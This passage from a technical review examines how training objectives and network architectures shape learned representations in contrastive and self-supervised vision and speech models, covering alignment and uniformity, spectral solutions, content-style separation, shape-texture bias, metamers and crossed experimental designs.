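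In their experiments, ResNet-50 networks trained without labels stayed within the bound, and the gap between the two losses shrank as the number of classes grew. But the representations were far from identical. With 100 labelled images per class, linear probes on CIFAR-100 reached 61.7% for the network trained without labels and 73.7% for the one trained with them, compared with 86.3% and 95.6% on CIFAR-10. The clusters also had different shapes. Training without labels made the classes easy to separate but not tight. It cut the spread of each class along the line towards another class's mean by about a factor of ten, relative to the distance between the means, but reduced the overall spread only modestly.

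Luthra and colleagues acknowledge that two losses can be close in value and still have different minima. To address this, *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves that the similarity tables of the two networks stay close during training, which keeps their CKA and RSA scores above a minimum. The bound also assumes that the cosines are not divided by a temperature. Dividing them by 0.1, a common choice, turns *e*² into *e*²⁰, about 485 million, which makes the bound useless for any realistic number of classes, although the actual gap may still be small.

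A deeper problem is that the bound holds for every balanced labelling. If the images of CIFAR-100 are divided into a hundred random groups, the loss without labels is just as close to the loss for those groups as to the loss for the real classes. No network can collapse onto both groupings, so counting negatives cannot explain why the clusters match the real classes rather than arbitrary sets of images. The explanation must also involve the choice of positive pairs, the images or the network. Luthra and colleagues cite one explanation that involves all three: a network of limited flexibility cannot split a natural cluster without also separating some images from their own altered copies, which the loss penalises.

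## What decides which differences between inputs a network ignores?

In a contrastive loss without labels, only the positive pairs mark two different inputs as alike. If both views of a photograph are crops with shifted colours, the loss falls when the network represents them identically, which requires it to ignore position and colour. A researcher who chooses how to alter the inputs therefore also chooses, often unintentionally, what the network learns to ignore.

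### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, split InfoNCE into two parts. They take representations of length 1, which lie on a sphere, and let the number of negatives *M* grow. After subtracting log *M*, which doesn't depend on the network, the loss approaches

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[f(x)^\top f(y)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x^-)^\top f(x)/\tau}\Big]$$

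The first average runs over positive pairs and the second over unrelated inputs. The first term is lowest when the two members of every positive pair have the same representation, which Wang and Isola call alignment. The second is lowest when the representations spread evenly over the sphere, which they call uniformity.

Neither alignment nor uniformity is useful alone. A network can be perfectly aligned by mapping every image to one point, or perfectly uniform by scattering images at random over the sphere, separating even two crops of one photograph. Wang and Isola took a network trained at a badly chosen temperature and continued its training on a measure of alignment, a measure of uniformity, or both. Classification got worse when they optimised only one and improved steadily when they optimised both. Among 306 networks trained on STL-10, a collection of small photographs, the most accurate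 were those that did well on both measures. Training on the two measures directly, without InfoNCE, gave 81.2% accuracy against 80.5% for the best InfoNCE network. With sentences, it was less accurate than InfoNCE at classifying the sentiment of film reviews (73.8% against 77.5%), so the two properties may not account for everything InfoNCE does.

Perfect alignment maps both inputs in every positive pair to the same point. If A and B form a positive pair, and so do B and C, then A and C must also share that point, and so on along any chain of pairs. For example, a crop of plain grass could come from a photograph of a cow or of a football match, so it can link other crops of the two photographs. Once such chains connect all the inputs, perfect alignment puts everything at one point. To avoid this, the network has to leave some positive pairs apart, and the loss then depends on which differences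 it keeps.

### The graph of positive pairs

We know the best compromise exactly for one family of losses. In this family, the loss is the average squared distance between the representations of a positive pair, and the representations must be whitened, meaning that over all inputs each coordinate has mean zero and variance one, and different coordinates are uncorrelated. Whitening prevents collapse without negatives. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) gives the solution for a finite set of inputs.

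Treat each input as a node in a graph, and give the link between *x* and *y* a weight equal to the probability π(*x*, *y*) that they turn up as a positive pair. Dividing each weight by $\sqrt{p(x)\,p(y)}$, where *p* is how often an input occurs, gives a matrix with eigenvalues $1 = \mu_0 \ge \mu_1 \ge \mu_2 \ge \dots$ The lowest loss that a network with *k* output dimensions can reach is

$$2\sum_{i=1}^{k} (1-\mu_i)$$

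The network reaches the optimum by dividing the top *k* eigenvectors by $\sqrt{p(x)}$ and using them as its coordinates, leaving out the first, which would give every input the same value. If $\mu_k$ is strictly larger than $\mu_{k+1}$, all optimal networks have this representation up to rotation.

A single coordinate is enough to see why. Let *h*(*x*) be a code with mean zero and variance one. Then

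$$\mathbb{E}\,\big(h(x)-h(y)\big)^2 = 2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,[h(x)\,h(y)]$$

and the last average is the correlation between the codes of the two members of a positive pair. The loss is lowest for the code that positive pairs disturb least. A second coordinate has to be uncorrelated with the first, so it takes the next best code, and so on down the list. The eigenvalues are these correlations.

Suppose a dataset has four equally common images: a cup and a shoe, each in bright and in dim light. A positive pair consists of one image and a second that differs from it in light with probability *p* and, independently, in object with probability *q*. Real pairs sometimes differ in object too, for example when two crops of one street scene show a car and a tree. A code for the object is +1 for both cups and −1 for both shoes. It stays the same across a pair with probability 1 − *q* and flips with probability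 *q*, so its correlation across pairs is (1 − *q*) − *q* = 1 − 2*q*. Likewise, a code for the light has correlation 1 − 2*p*.

| Code | Bright cup, dim cup, bright shoe, dim shoe | Correlation across pairs | *p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.05 | *p* = 0.05, *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | +1, +1, −1, −1 | 1 − 2*q* | 0.9 | 0 |
| Light | +1, −1, +1, −1 | 1 − 2*p* | 0 | 0.9 |
| Combination of the two | +1, −1, −1, +1 | (1 − 2*p*)(1 − 2*q*) | 0 | 0 |

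Every other code with mean zero and variance one is a mixture of these three, and its correlation is a weighted average of theirs, so it can't exceed the highest of the three. With *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.05, the optimal network with one output dimension gives both cups one value and both shoes another, for a loss of 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2, and its output carries no information about the light. If we swap the two probabilities, the optimal network codes the light and its output no longer distinguishes cups from shoes, although the images, the network and the loss formula are the same.

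The number of output dimensions also affects which differences a network ignores. If *p* is 0.3 and *q* is still 0.05, the correlations are 0.9 for the object, 0.4 for the light and 0.36 for the combination. A network with two output dimensions then codes both object and light. Because whitening gives every coordinate the same variance, the bright cup is as far from the dim cup as from the bright shoe. The pairs determine the order in which the network codes differences, and the number of output dimensions, which is part of the architecture, determines how many it codes.

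Balestriero and LeCun derive a rule of this kind for ordinary augmentations such as cropping. Two crops of one photograph share nuisance features such as viewpoint and lighting. If cropping preserves one of these nuisance features better than it preserves the *k*-th most stable feature of the scene, a network with *k* dimensions uses at least one of them to encode the nuisance. They use this result to prove when the representations of image and text networks will agree.

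Like the unconstrained features model, the proof assumes that the network can give any input any representation. It therefore can't be used to predict how a real network will treat two images that look alike but never form a pair. A real network will often treat them alike anyway.

### Losses that prescribe the overall distribution

Exact whitening is awkward to enforce during training. VICReg, whose name stands for variance, invariance and covariance, uses penalties instead:

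$$L = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\lVert z - z^+\rVert^2 + \mu \sum_j \max(0,\, 1 - \sigma_j) + \nu \sum_{i \ne j} C_{ij}^2$$

Here $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of coordinate *j* over a batch, and $C_{ij}$ is the covariance of two coordinates. The first term aligns positive pairs, the second stops any coordinate from shrinking to a constant, and the third stops coordinates from duplicating each other. Balestriero and LeCun note that VICReg has the spectral solution described above in the limit where the penalties enforce whitening.

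Whitening fixes only means, variances and correlations. *LeJEPA* (2025) adds a term called SIGReg, which pushes the whole distribution of representations towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution that looks the same in every direction. (JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, although its objective is mainly what distinguishes it.) The paper justifies this target with a proof that it minimises the worst-case error on later tasks. The method worked on more than 60 architectures, the largest with 1.8 billion parameters.

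A target distribution fixes the overall shape of the cloud but not where each input lands in it. A network that mapped inputs to random points in a Gaussian cloud would satisfy SIGReg perfectly, so the arrangement still has to come from the positive pairs. Trained networks also don't reach the target, so the formula of a loss doesn't reliably predict the shape of the cloud it produces. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, found that the two parts of the loss conflict. In an isotropic Gaussian, the length of a vector is independent of its direction, but the alignment term ties them together. Their replacement, PolarReg, prescribes how lengths and directions are each distributed without requiring independence, and matched LeJEPA's accuracy on ImageNet in 4.7 times fewer epochs.

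### Content and style

The four-image example has two differences and four inputs. Real images vary continuously in many ways at once, and these ways often depend on each other, as when polar animals tend to be white. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, proved a theorem for this case. They describe each image as *x* = *f*(*c*, *s*), where the content *c* collects everything that stays the same across a positive pair and the style *s* everything that may change. The theorem assumes that

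- the function *f* is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so each image determines its content and style;
- the factors vary continuously, with a smooth probability density that is positive almost everywhere;
- every style factor changes with some positive probability, alone or with others, and can move a little in any direction from its current value.

Style may depend on content in any way. Let *g* be a smooth encoder with exactly as many output dimensions as there are content factors, each output between 0 and 1, and let it minimise

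$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde{x})\rVert^2 - H(g(x))$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the altered image and *H* is entropy, which is greatest when the outputs fill their space evenly. The result is that *g*(*x*) is an invertible function of the content alone.

The proof works by contradiction. An encoder that depends only on content can bring the first term to zero while filling its output space evenly, so any optimal encoder must do both. Suppose an optimal encoder also depended on the angle of a lamp. Then a small change of angle would somewhere change the output. Positive pairs include such changes with positive probability, so the first term would be above zero. The proof then shows that a smooth encoder whose output fills the space evenly cannot map two different contents to the same output. With many negatives, InfoNCE approaches alignment plus an entropy term, so von Kügelgen and colleagues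 take the theorem to explain why contrastive learning works.

The theorem determines which information survives but not the distances between representations, because an invertible function can bend and stretch the content space until an image has quite different neighbours. It also separates content from style more sharply than the spectral solution does, since any factor that changes between positive pairs counts as style, however rarely it changes. This separation depends on the output having exactly as many dimensions as the content. When von Kügelgen and colleagues gave their encoders more, the extra dimensions encoded style, because doing so raises the entropy of the output.

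To test the theory on images, they rendered pictures of seven kinds of object with known positions, rotations and colours, and trained a ResNet-18 on them with InfoNCE under various augmentations. They then tried to recover each factor from the network's eight outputs, with a score of 1 meaning perfect recovery.

| Augmentation | Object class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
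| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

Colour distortion removed hue from the representation and cropping removed position, as the theorem predicts. Neither alteration changes an object's class, so class should count as content in every row, but the network lost most of the class information when it trained with only one of the two. With crops alone, it could match two views of an image by background colour, largely without using the object. The theorem rules out such shortcuts only at the exact optimum and under its assumptions, and von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge that image-level alterations probably violate some of those assumptions.

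### One task's nuisance is another's signal

An augmentation that helps with one task can remove information needed for another. In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with MoCo, a contrastive method. They then fitted linear probes to name the object in an image and to identify which of four angles the image had been rotated by. Adding random rotations to the augmentations cut accuracy on the rotation task from 61.1% to 43.3%, where guessing gives 25%, and slightly reduced accuracy on objects, from 81.0% to 79.4%.

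One control fits the theory badly. When both views of an image had the same rotation, the network no longer had to ignore the angle to align them, and the angle would have helped distinguish the image from its negatives. The probe still reached only 45.5%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that changing the distribution of input images does not easily repair the damage. The result also suggests that what positive pairs share doesn't fully predict what a network keeps.

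Their remedy is to train several output spaces on top of one shared network. In one space, positive pairs differ in every alteration. In each of the others, positive pairs share one alteration, such as the colour shift, and the loss also separates views of the same image that differ in it. The shared layers therefore have to retain the colour and rotation information that these spaces use. This raised the rotation probe's accuracy to 65.2%, with object accuracy at 80.2%. On iNaturalist, a collection of 1,010 species in which colour often matters, a version with separate spaces for colour and rotation reached 44.0%, against 36.2% for plain MoCo. On the original ImageNet classes, it scored 79.2%, below plain MoCo's 81.0%.

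### Shape and texture

Labels also define which inputs are equivalent, because every altered copy of a labelled image keeps its label. Researchers can therefore compare how augmentation, loss and architecture affect a single preference, that between shape and texture. Given a picture of a knife with the skin of an elephant, people usually answer "knife" and convolutional networks trained on ImageNet usually answer "elephant". Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested networks on 1,200 such pictures. They define shape bias as the percentage of answers matching the shape, among those matching either the shape or the texture.

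Augmentation had the largest effect. The standard recipe crops each training image at random, sometimes to as little as 8% of its area, which cuts up outlines but leaves textures intact. Replacing random crops with central ones raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 19.5% to 28.4%. Keeping random crops but adding colour distortion, blur and noise raised it to 36.1%. Shape bias reached 62.2% with a minimum crop of 64% of the image, stronger alterations and longer training, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

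Hermann and colleagues also trained two architectures with each of several objectives. They then froze the convolutional layers and trained new final layers to predict the ImageNet labels, so that every network could classify images.

| Objective | Shape bias, AlexNet (%) | Shape bias, ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 29.8 | 21.9 |
| Predicting how far an image was rotated | 47.0 | 32.3 |
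| Exemplar (altered copies of an image stay close) | 29.9 | 14.4 |
| SimCLR (InfoNCE with crops, colour distortion and blur) | – | 37.0 |
| Class labels with SimCLR's augmentations | – | 40.4 |

When the augmentations are matched, the supervised network is slightly more shape-based than SimCLR (last two rows), although SimCLR scores far higher than ordinary supervised training. AlexNet, an older and shallower convolutional network, scores 8 to 16 points higher than ResNet-50 under the same objective, a gap about as large as the differences among the first three objectives. Replacing convolution with attention in a ResNet-50 changed its shape bias only slightly, from 23.2% to 20.2%.

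Hermann and colleagues conclude that the data matter more than either the objective or the architecture, but they count augmentation as data. This report counts it as part of the objective, and under that definition their results suggest that the objective matters most.

A network with texture bias classifies images more by texture than by shape, but its representation may still contain the shape. A linear probe on AlexNet's last convolutional features identified the shape in 77.9% of cases and the texture in 65.6%, where chance is about 6%. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Shape was harder to decode in later layers, so part of the preference for texture arises near the output.

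A reconstruction objective penalizes every missing detail and uses no positive pairs. *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared two vision transformers of the same design, both trained on ImageNet without labels. One learned to match altered views of an image (MoCo v3), and the other learned to fill in hidden patches (SimMIM). In the later layers of the contrastive network, every position in the image attended to almost the same region, the outline of the main object, and the patch representations became similar. In the reconstruction network, each patch attended mostly to its surroundings, and the patch representations stayed distinct.

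When Park and colleagues altered the textures of the test images or added fine-grained noise, linear probes lost more accuracy on the reconstruction network than on the contrastive one. The reconstruction network also separated the classes better in its early layers and worse in its late layers. Since the two networks have the same architecture, these differences must come from how they were trained. Training on a weighted sum of both losses worked better than training on either alone. Park and colleagues also report that the contrastive network relied on shape more than a supervised one did, but the comparison with SimCLR's augmentations above suggests that the loss may not be the reason.

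*A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2024) explains the contrast between the two objectives using a simplified transformer with one attention layer. Each artificial image has one large area, whose patches all share a feature, and several small areas with features of their own. To restore a hidden patch from a small area, the network has to find that area's visible patches, and Huang and colleagues prove that training achieves this even when the large area has far more patches. The large area is enough to match two views of an image, and under the contrastive loss every patch ends up attending to it. The proof covers gradient descent, not just the optimum, but real transformers have many layers and real images don't divide so clearly into such areas.

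### Images that a network cannot tell apart

All these experiments test differences that a researcher thought of in advance. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for a network's invariances without guessing what they were. They started with an image of random noise and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until the activations at a chosen layer matched those for a natural photograph. The result is a metamer, an image that later layers process in the same way as the photograph, even if it looks different to us.

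People then sorted the metamers of ten vision networks into 16 categories. They recognised metamers from early layers, but their accuracy fell to near chance for the last layers, where many metamers still looked like noise. The networks classified the metamers as they did the original images. The result was the same for two speech-recognition networks, tested with sounds, and for four vision networks trained without labels. Training on images with altered textures to reduce texture bias did not change it.

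The theory of positive pairs doesn't predict these invariances. A loss is an average over training inputs, which don't include near-noise images, so it doesn't constrain where the network maps them. Feather and colleagues found that people recognised a network's metamers best when other networks recognised them too. Part of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network and not required by its task. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this by showing that optimising one image against several networks in turn, which removes the invariances that only one of them has, can produce natural-looking, recognisable metamers even for late layers.

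Metamers sample only part of what a network ignores. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) introduces a gradient-free search for images that differ as much as possible from a reference but leave the network's response unchanged. The images it found were much further from the reference than metamers were. For late layers of standard networks, other networks also recognised these images far more often than metamers. A network can therefore have noise-like metamers even if most of its invariances aren't strange.

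Changes to training and to architecture both made metamers more recognisable. Adversarial training, which adds small perturbations chosen to mislead the network and keeps the correct label, helped in every vision network Feather and colleagues tried, while random perturbations of the same size did not. They also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that resisted adversarial perturbations equally well. One smoothed its signals before reducing their resolution, and the other began with a fixed stage modelled on the primary visual cortex. The version with smoothing had much more recognisable metamers.

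### Invariance built into the network

That smoothing repairs a flaw in an invariance that convolutional networks have by design. When the input of a convolutional layer shifts, the responses shift with it. If a filter gives the responses (0, 3, 0, 0) and the pattern moves one step to the right, they become (0, 0, 3, 0). The average over all positions is 0.75 in both cases, so it doesn't depend on where the pattern is. This holds even with untrained, random weights, and for noise as well as photographs. Invariance that a network learns from positive pairs is usually approximate, and nothing guarantees it for inputs unlike the training data.

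The architecture limits which codes are available, and the objective selects among them, as the four-image example shows. Suppose dim light only scales the pixel values down, and the network's first layer divides every image by its total brightness. The bright cup and the dim cup are then identical from the second layer on, so only the object is left to code. With *p* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.5, an unrestricted network would code the light and have a loss of 0.2, but this one has to code the object, and its loss is 2.

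In practice the built-in invariance is imperfect. Most convolutional networks discard some positions between layers to save computation. If a layer keeps only the first and third of the four responses above, the original pattern gives (0, 0) and the shifted one (0, 3), so the averages are 0 and 1.5. Smoothing before discarding reduces the difference. Padding at the edges of the image also provides information about position. Von Kügelgen and colleagues used a ResNet-18, a type of network that averages over all positions before its final layer. After training it with colour distortion, they could still recover the object's position with a score of 0.61. Some of that may come from perspective and shading, which change as an object moves through a rendered scene. Training the same network with large crops instead lowered the score to 0.09.

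## When objective and architecture are varied separately, which changes the representation more?

Most of the experiments described so far changed one factor and held the other fixed, which can show that a factor matters but not that it matters more than the other. Hermann and colleagues trained both AlexNet and ResNet-50 with several objectives, but measured only the networks' bias toward shape or texture. Other studies, of speech, images and graphs, have varied both factors and compared whole representations.

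### The logic of a crossed design

Suppose we train a convolutional network and a transformer on the same images, each once with class labels and once with InfoNCE. Of the six possible pairs of these networks, two share only the objective, two share only the architecture, and two share neither. If linear CKA averages 0.7 for pairs that share the objective, 0.5 for pairs that share the architecture, and 0.4 for pairs that share neither, then sharing an objective raises similarity by 0.3 and sharing an architecture raises it by 0.1.

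If we had only the convolutional network trained on labels and the transformer trained with InfoNCE, we couldn't tell which factor made them differ. Studies that download finished networks often face a milder form of this problem. Chanda and Madiraju (2026), in *MOSAIC*, compared networks that analyse microscope images of tissue, and defined the effect of the objective as

$$\Delta_{\text{obj}} = \mathbb{E}[S_{ij} \mid o_i = o_j] - \mathbb{E}[S_{ij} \mid o_i \ne o_j]$$

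where $S_{ij}$ is the similarity of networks *i* and *j*, and $o_i$ is the objective of network *i*. They defined the effect of architecture in the same way. Over 42 combinations of image set and similarity measure, the objective effect averaged 0.076 and was always positive. The architecture effect averaged 0.051 and was negative seven times.

The architecture effect can be negative even when sharing an architecture makes networks more alike. In the four-network example, it is 0.5 − (0.7 + 0.4)/2 = −0.05, because the pairs with different architectures include the two very similar pairs that share an objective. It is safer to compare each kind of pair with the pairs that share neither objective nor architecture.

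Chanda and Madiraju also note that one of their networks, a ResNet-50, was both the only one trained on labels and the only purely convolutional one. This overlap may explain why the two effects were nearly equal on one of their two image collections (0.192 and 0.180 in linear CKA at the highest magnification). They cite Mishra and Lotter's earlier comparison of six pathology networks, which found no consistent evidence that a shared type of training makes representations more similar.

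An ideal experiment would train every architecture with every objective, using the same data and several random starting points. The repeated runs would show how much two networks differ by chance alone. But some combinations are hard to build, and a training schedule that suits one objective may work poorly for another.

### Nine speech networks

An early test of this kind came from speech. Chung, Belinkov and Glass (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, trained nine networks without labels on the same 960 hours of people reading aloud. The input was a spectrogram, which records how much energy the sound has at each pitch from moment to moment, cut into short frames. The networks had one of three objectives:

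| Objective | Task | Networks trained |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive predictive coding (APC) | Predict the values of a later frame | Recurrent and transformer, each in a forward and a two-way version |
| Masked predictive coding (MPC) | Restore hidden frames | Recurrent and transformer, both two-way |
| Contrastive predictive coding (CPC) | Pick out the true later frame from negatives, with InfoNCE | Recurrent with negatives from many speakers; recurrent and convolutional with negatives from the same recording |

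Chung and colleagues compared the networks on two other speech collections with linear CKA and with SVCCA, which looks for directions in which two representations are correlated. On both collections and by both measures, networks with the same objective were always more similar than networks with different objectives. For instance, the forward recurrent APC network was closer to the APC transformers than to the recurrent CPC networks, which were also forward. APC and MPC, which both predict the values of frames, were closer to each other than to CPC.

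Within APC, reading in one direction or two changed the representation more than using recurrent or transformer layers. The two-way networks combine a network that predicts later frames with a separately trained one that predicts earlier frames. Chung and colleagues treat direction as part of the architecture, but the second network has a different prediction task, so part of this effect arguably comes from the objective.

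The choice of negatives mattered too. The recurrent and convolutional networks that took their negatives from the same recording as the target frame were more alike than the two recurrent CPC networks with different negatives. Frames from the same recording share a speaker, so the voice can't help to pick out the right one. Chung and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the speaker from 15 training checkpoints of each of four networks. The correlation between loss and probe errors was 0.76 with negatives from many speakers and −0.07 with negatives from the same recording.

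At the end of training, the probe misidentified the speaker 40.6% of the time when the negatives came from the same recording and 8.6% when they came from many speakers. The network trained with same-recording negatives was slightly better at recognising speech sounds, with an error rate of 32.8% against 34.9%. It still retained some speaker information, because the probe had to choose among 259 speakers and was right 59% of the time. Chung and colleagues' conclusion that it did not learn speaker information is therefore too strong. Representing the voice did not help the network meet the objective, but the objective did not require the network to remove that information.

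The networks do not cover every combination of objective and architecture. No MPC network is unidirectional, no CPC network is a transformer, and the only convolutional network uses CPC. In the comparisons that hold direction and building block fixed, the objective still changes the representation more, but these comparisons cover small networks of about three layers.

### Three objectives on one vision transformer

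*Objectives Matter* (Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues, 2023) compares three objectives on one vision transformer architecture, ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet without labels. MoCo v3 and DINO are joint-embedding methods. DINO trains a network to match the output that a slowly changing copy of itself gives for another view of the same image. The masked autoencoder (MAE) learns to restore the pixels of hidden patches.

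Under linear CKA, MoCo v3 and DINO were very similar until the last three of the transformer's twelve blocks. MAE differed from both much earlier. Its first quarter resembled the first half of the two joint-embedding networks, and the rest resembled their second half. The differences were largest in the attention and normalisation layers and smaller in the fully connected ones. The early and middle attention layers of MoCo v3 had no counterpart in MAE. This fits the finding by Park and colleagues that contrastive training makes attention cover the main object, while reconstruction keeps attention local.

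MAE differs from the joint-embedding methods both in its loss and in hiding patches. To separate these differences, Shekhar and colleagues added a masked Siamese network, which hides patches but has a joint-embedding loss. Its representations were much closer to those of DINO and MoCo v3 than to MAE's, so hiding patches does not by itself produce MAE's geometry.

To compare the effects of objective and architecture, Shekhar and colleagues used convolutional networks trained with similar objectives: ResNet-50 for DINO and MoCo v3, and ConvNeXt V2 for MAE. A joint-embedding transformer was consistently more similar to a joint-embedding convolutional network than to the MAE transformer. The result was weaker for reconstruction. Between layers at similar depths, the MAE transformer was about as similar to its convolutional counterpart as to a joint-embedding transformer. Sharing an objective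 gave higher similarity than sharing an architecture only for layers far apart in depth. Shekhar and colleagues conclude that the objective matters more for both families, but layers at matching depths seem the more natural comparison for reconstruction, and there the two factors mattered about equally.

The networks also differed in how easily a linear probe could read the ImageNet classes from them:

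| Objective | Probe on final layer (%) | With the best intermediate layer added (%) | With all layers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 77.8 | 78.0 | 77.2 |
| MoCo v3 | 76.3 | 76.6 | 75.8 |
| MAE | 67.7 | 69.5 | 70.1 |

MAE gained up to 2.4 points from its earlier layers, while the joint-embedding networks gained almost nothing. Using a three-layer probe instead of a one-layer probe also improved MAE's score by 1.3 points. Some class information is therefore present in MAE but spread over several layers or hard to separate with a flat boundary. Most of the gap remains, but it also depends on the task. When Shekhar and colleagues used the frozen networks to locate objects in photographs, MAE scored 30.3 and MoCo v3 28.8, although ordinary DINO did best at 32.6.

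An image generator trained to reconstruct photographs from the final layer showed what that layer retained. Starting from a joint-embedding representation, the generator drew the object facing left in some attempts and right in others. Starting from MAE, it always kept the original direction. The training settings for MoCo v3 and DINO include mirroring among the image alterations, so the loss rewarded representing both directions the same way. A reconstruction loss would not reward this invariance even with mirrored training images, because the network would have to restore the mirrored pixels.

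These comparisons are less controlled than the shared transformer suggests, because MAE trained for 800 epochs and the other two for 300, and the alterations also differed. Not everyone finds the two families far apart. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, 2023) reports "non-trivial similarity" between reconstruction-based and contrastive vision transformers.

### Early layers and late layers

The effect of the objective also depends on the layer. Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues trained six ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, three with labels and three with SimCLR, which uses InfoNCE (*Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, 2021). Linear CKA between the supervised and SimCLR networks was high through most of the depth and dropped quickly in the last of the four groups of blocks.

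In those last layers, each network fitted its own objective. The supervised representations moved sharply towards the arrangement of the class labels. SimCLR's representations became much less sensitive to its augmentations, but the supervised network's representations did not become much less sensitive to their own, weaker augmentations. Linear probes predicted the class more accurately in deeper layers of both networks. Grigg and colleagues therefore attribute SimCLR's usefulness for classification to the intermediate layers it shares with supervised networks, rather than to agreement between the final representations.

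After the first few blocks, the changes each block added to its input were dissimilar in the two kinds of network, but the running totals stayed similar, possibly because skip connections carry the early features forward and each later change alters the total only a little. If so, the architecture accounts for some of the similarity.

Kornblith and colleagues found that ResNets trained with different classification losses had similar representations in their earlier blocks, but those networks were also trained on the same labels. Grigg and colleagues show that this similarity can arise even when one of the networks is trained without labels. Training length is a possible confounder in their comparison, since SimCLR ran for 1,300 epochs and the supervised networks for 300. The same architecture and images don't always produce similar early representations, because MAE and MoCo v3 share both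 and still diverge in their early layers.

Fine-tuning after pretraining also changes the representation. When Shekhar and colleagues fine-tuned MAE on class labels, its representations became highly similar to those of MoCo v3 before fine-tuning, and the attention layers changed most. *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026) compared the effects of fine-tuning across four pretraining objectives on the same vision transformer. Later layers generally changed more than earlier ones, but the depth at which changes began depended on both the pretraining objective and the new task.

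### The loss or the labels?

HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 are widely used speech networks with nearly the same architecture, in which convolutional layers process the sound wave and pass the result to a transformer. Both are trained on recordings with parts hidden, and learn to choose the right label for each hidden frame. wav2vec 2.0 learns its labels during training, and its loss contrasts the right label with labels from other hidden frames of the same recording. HuBERT chooses among all its labels, which researchers create before training by sorting frames into clusters. After one round of training, they cluster the network's own representations to get new labels and train a new network on those.

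In wav2vec 2.0, information about words and speech sounds declines in the last layers, but in HuBERT it doesn't. Some researchers had attributed this difference to the loss. Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, tested that explanation by training HuBERT and a version of it with wav2vec 2.0's contrastive loss, each for two rounds of labels, with 250,000 updates per round on 960 hours of speech. They used canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to measure how strongly each layer's representation correlated with the identity of the speech sound, the word and the speaker.

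The training round made a large difference to the representations, while the loss made almost none. In the first round, the correlation with words peaked at about 0.6 in the sixth and seventh layers and fell almost to its starting level by the last layer. In the second round, it peaked at about 0.66 in the ninth layer and declined far less. Correlation with the speaker, by contrast, dropped in the last layers of the second-round networks. These patterns held for both losses.

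A second-round network indirectly benefits from twice as much training, since its labels come from a network that has already been trained. To test whether this explained the result, Huo and Dunbar trained wav2vec 2.0 for 500,000 updates, as many as two rounds combined. It still behaved like a first-round network. The control is good but not perfect, because wav2vec 2.0 also learns its labels differently. Training a first-round HuBERT for 500,000 updates would have isolated the effect of training length. The number of clusters also rose from 100 to 500 between the first and second rounds, but this can't fully explain the result, since a third round, again with 500 clusters, further raised the correlation with words and lowered the correlation with speakers.

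Huo and Dunbar use "training objective" to mean only the type of loss, which is why their paper's title seems to contradict Chung and colleagues. If the labels are part of the objective, each new round changes the objective, and the experiment shows that labels can matter more than the loss formula. Zhou and colleagues' work on neural collapse suggested the same. Because the architecture hardly varied, we can't tell from the experiment whether it matters more than the labels or the loss formula.

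The two losses were also similar, since both reward the correct label over incorrect ones and differ only in which incorrect labels they include. The contrastive version drew its negatives from the same recording, as did the CPC network that lost much of its speaker information, but here this had no comparable effect. This is probably because CPC's candidates are pieces of sound, which carry the voice, while HuBERT's are cluster labels. The first-round clusters came from acoustic features that, as Huo and Dunbar note, already separate what is said from who says it. CCA might also miss a change in geometry, because it largely ignores stretching.

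Riera, Cerdeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Phone and Speaker Spatial Organization in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, also found that the prediction target shapes the last layers. They measured distances directly in six trained speech networks. HuBERT and a related network, WavLM, clustered speech sounds best in their last layers. Networks that reconstruct spectrograms clustered them less well there, and their last layers tracked the pitch and brightness of the voice about as closely as their first layers did, or more closely. Where a network grouped its points by speaker, it grouped them less by speech sound, because each sound was scattered across the speakers' clusters. However, the networks were trained on between 360 and 94,000 hours of speech, so the prediction target was not the only difference between them.

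### How far apart are the options?

Any ranking of the two factors depends on which options researchers compare. A study with two similar losses and two very different networks will probably find that architecture matters more, and the reverse choice will favour the objective. In *Efficient Training of Self-Supervised Speech Foundation Models on a Compute Budget*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested two network shapes with each of three speech objectives, including TERA, which reconstructs altered speech. One network had 3 wide layers and the other had 12 narrow ones, but both had the same number of weights and used the same amount of computation. They measured how well the frozen networks performed on downstream tasks, not the geometry of their representations.

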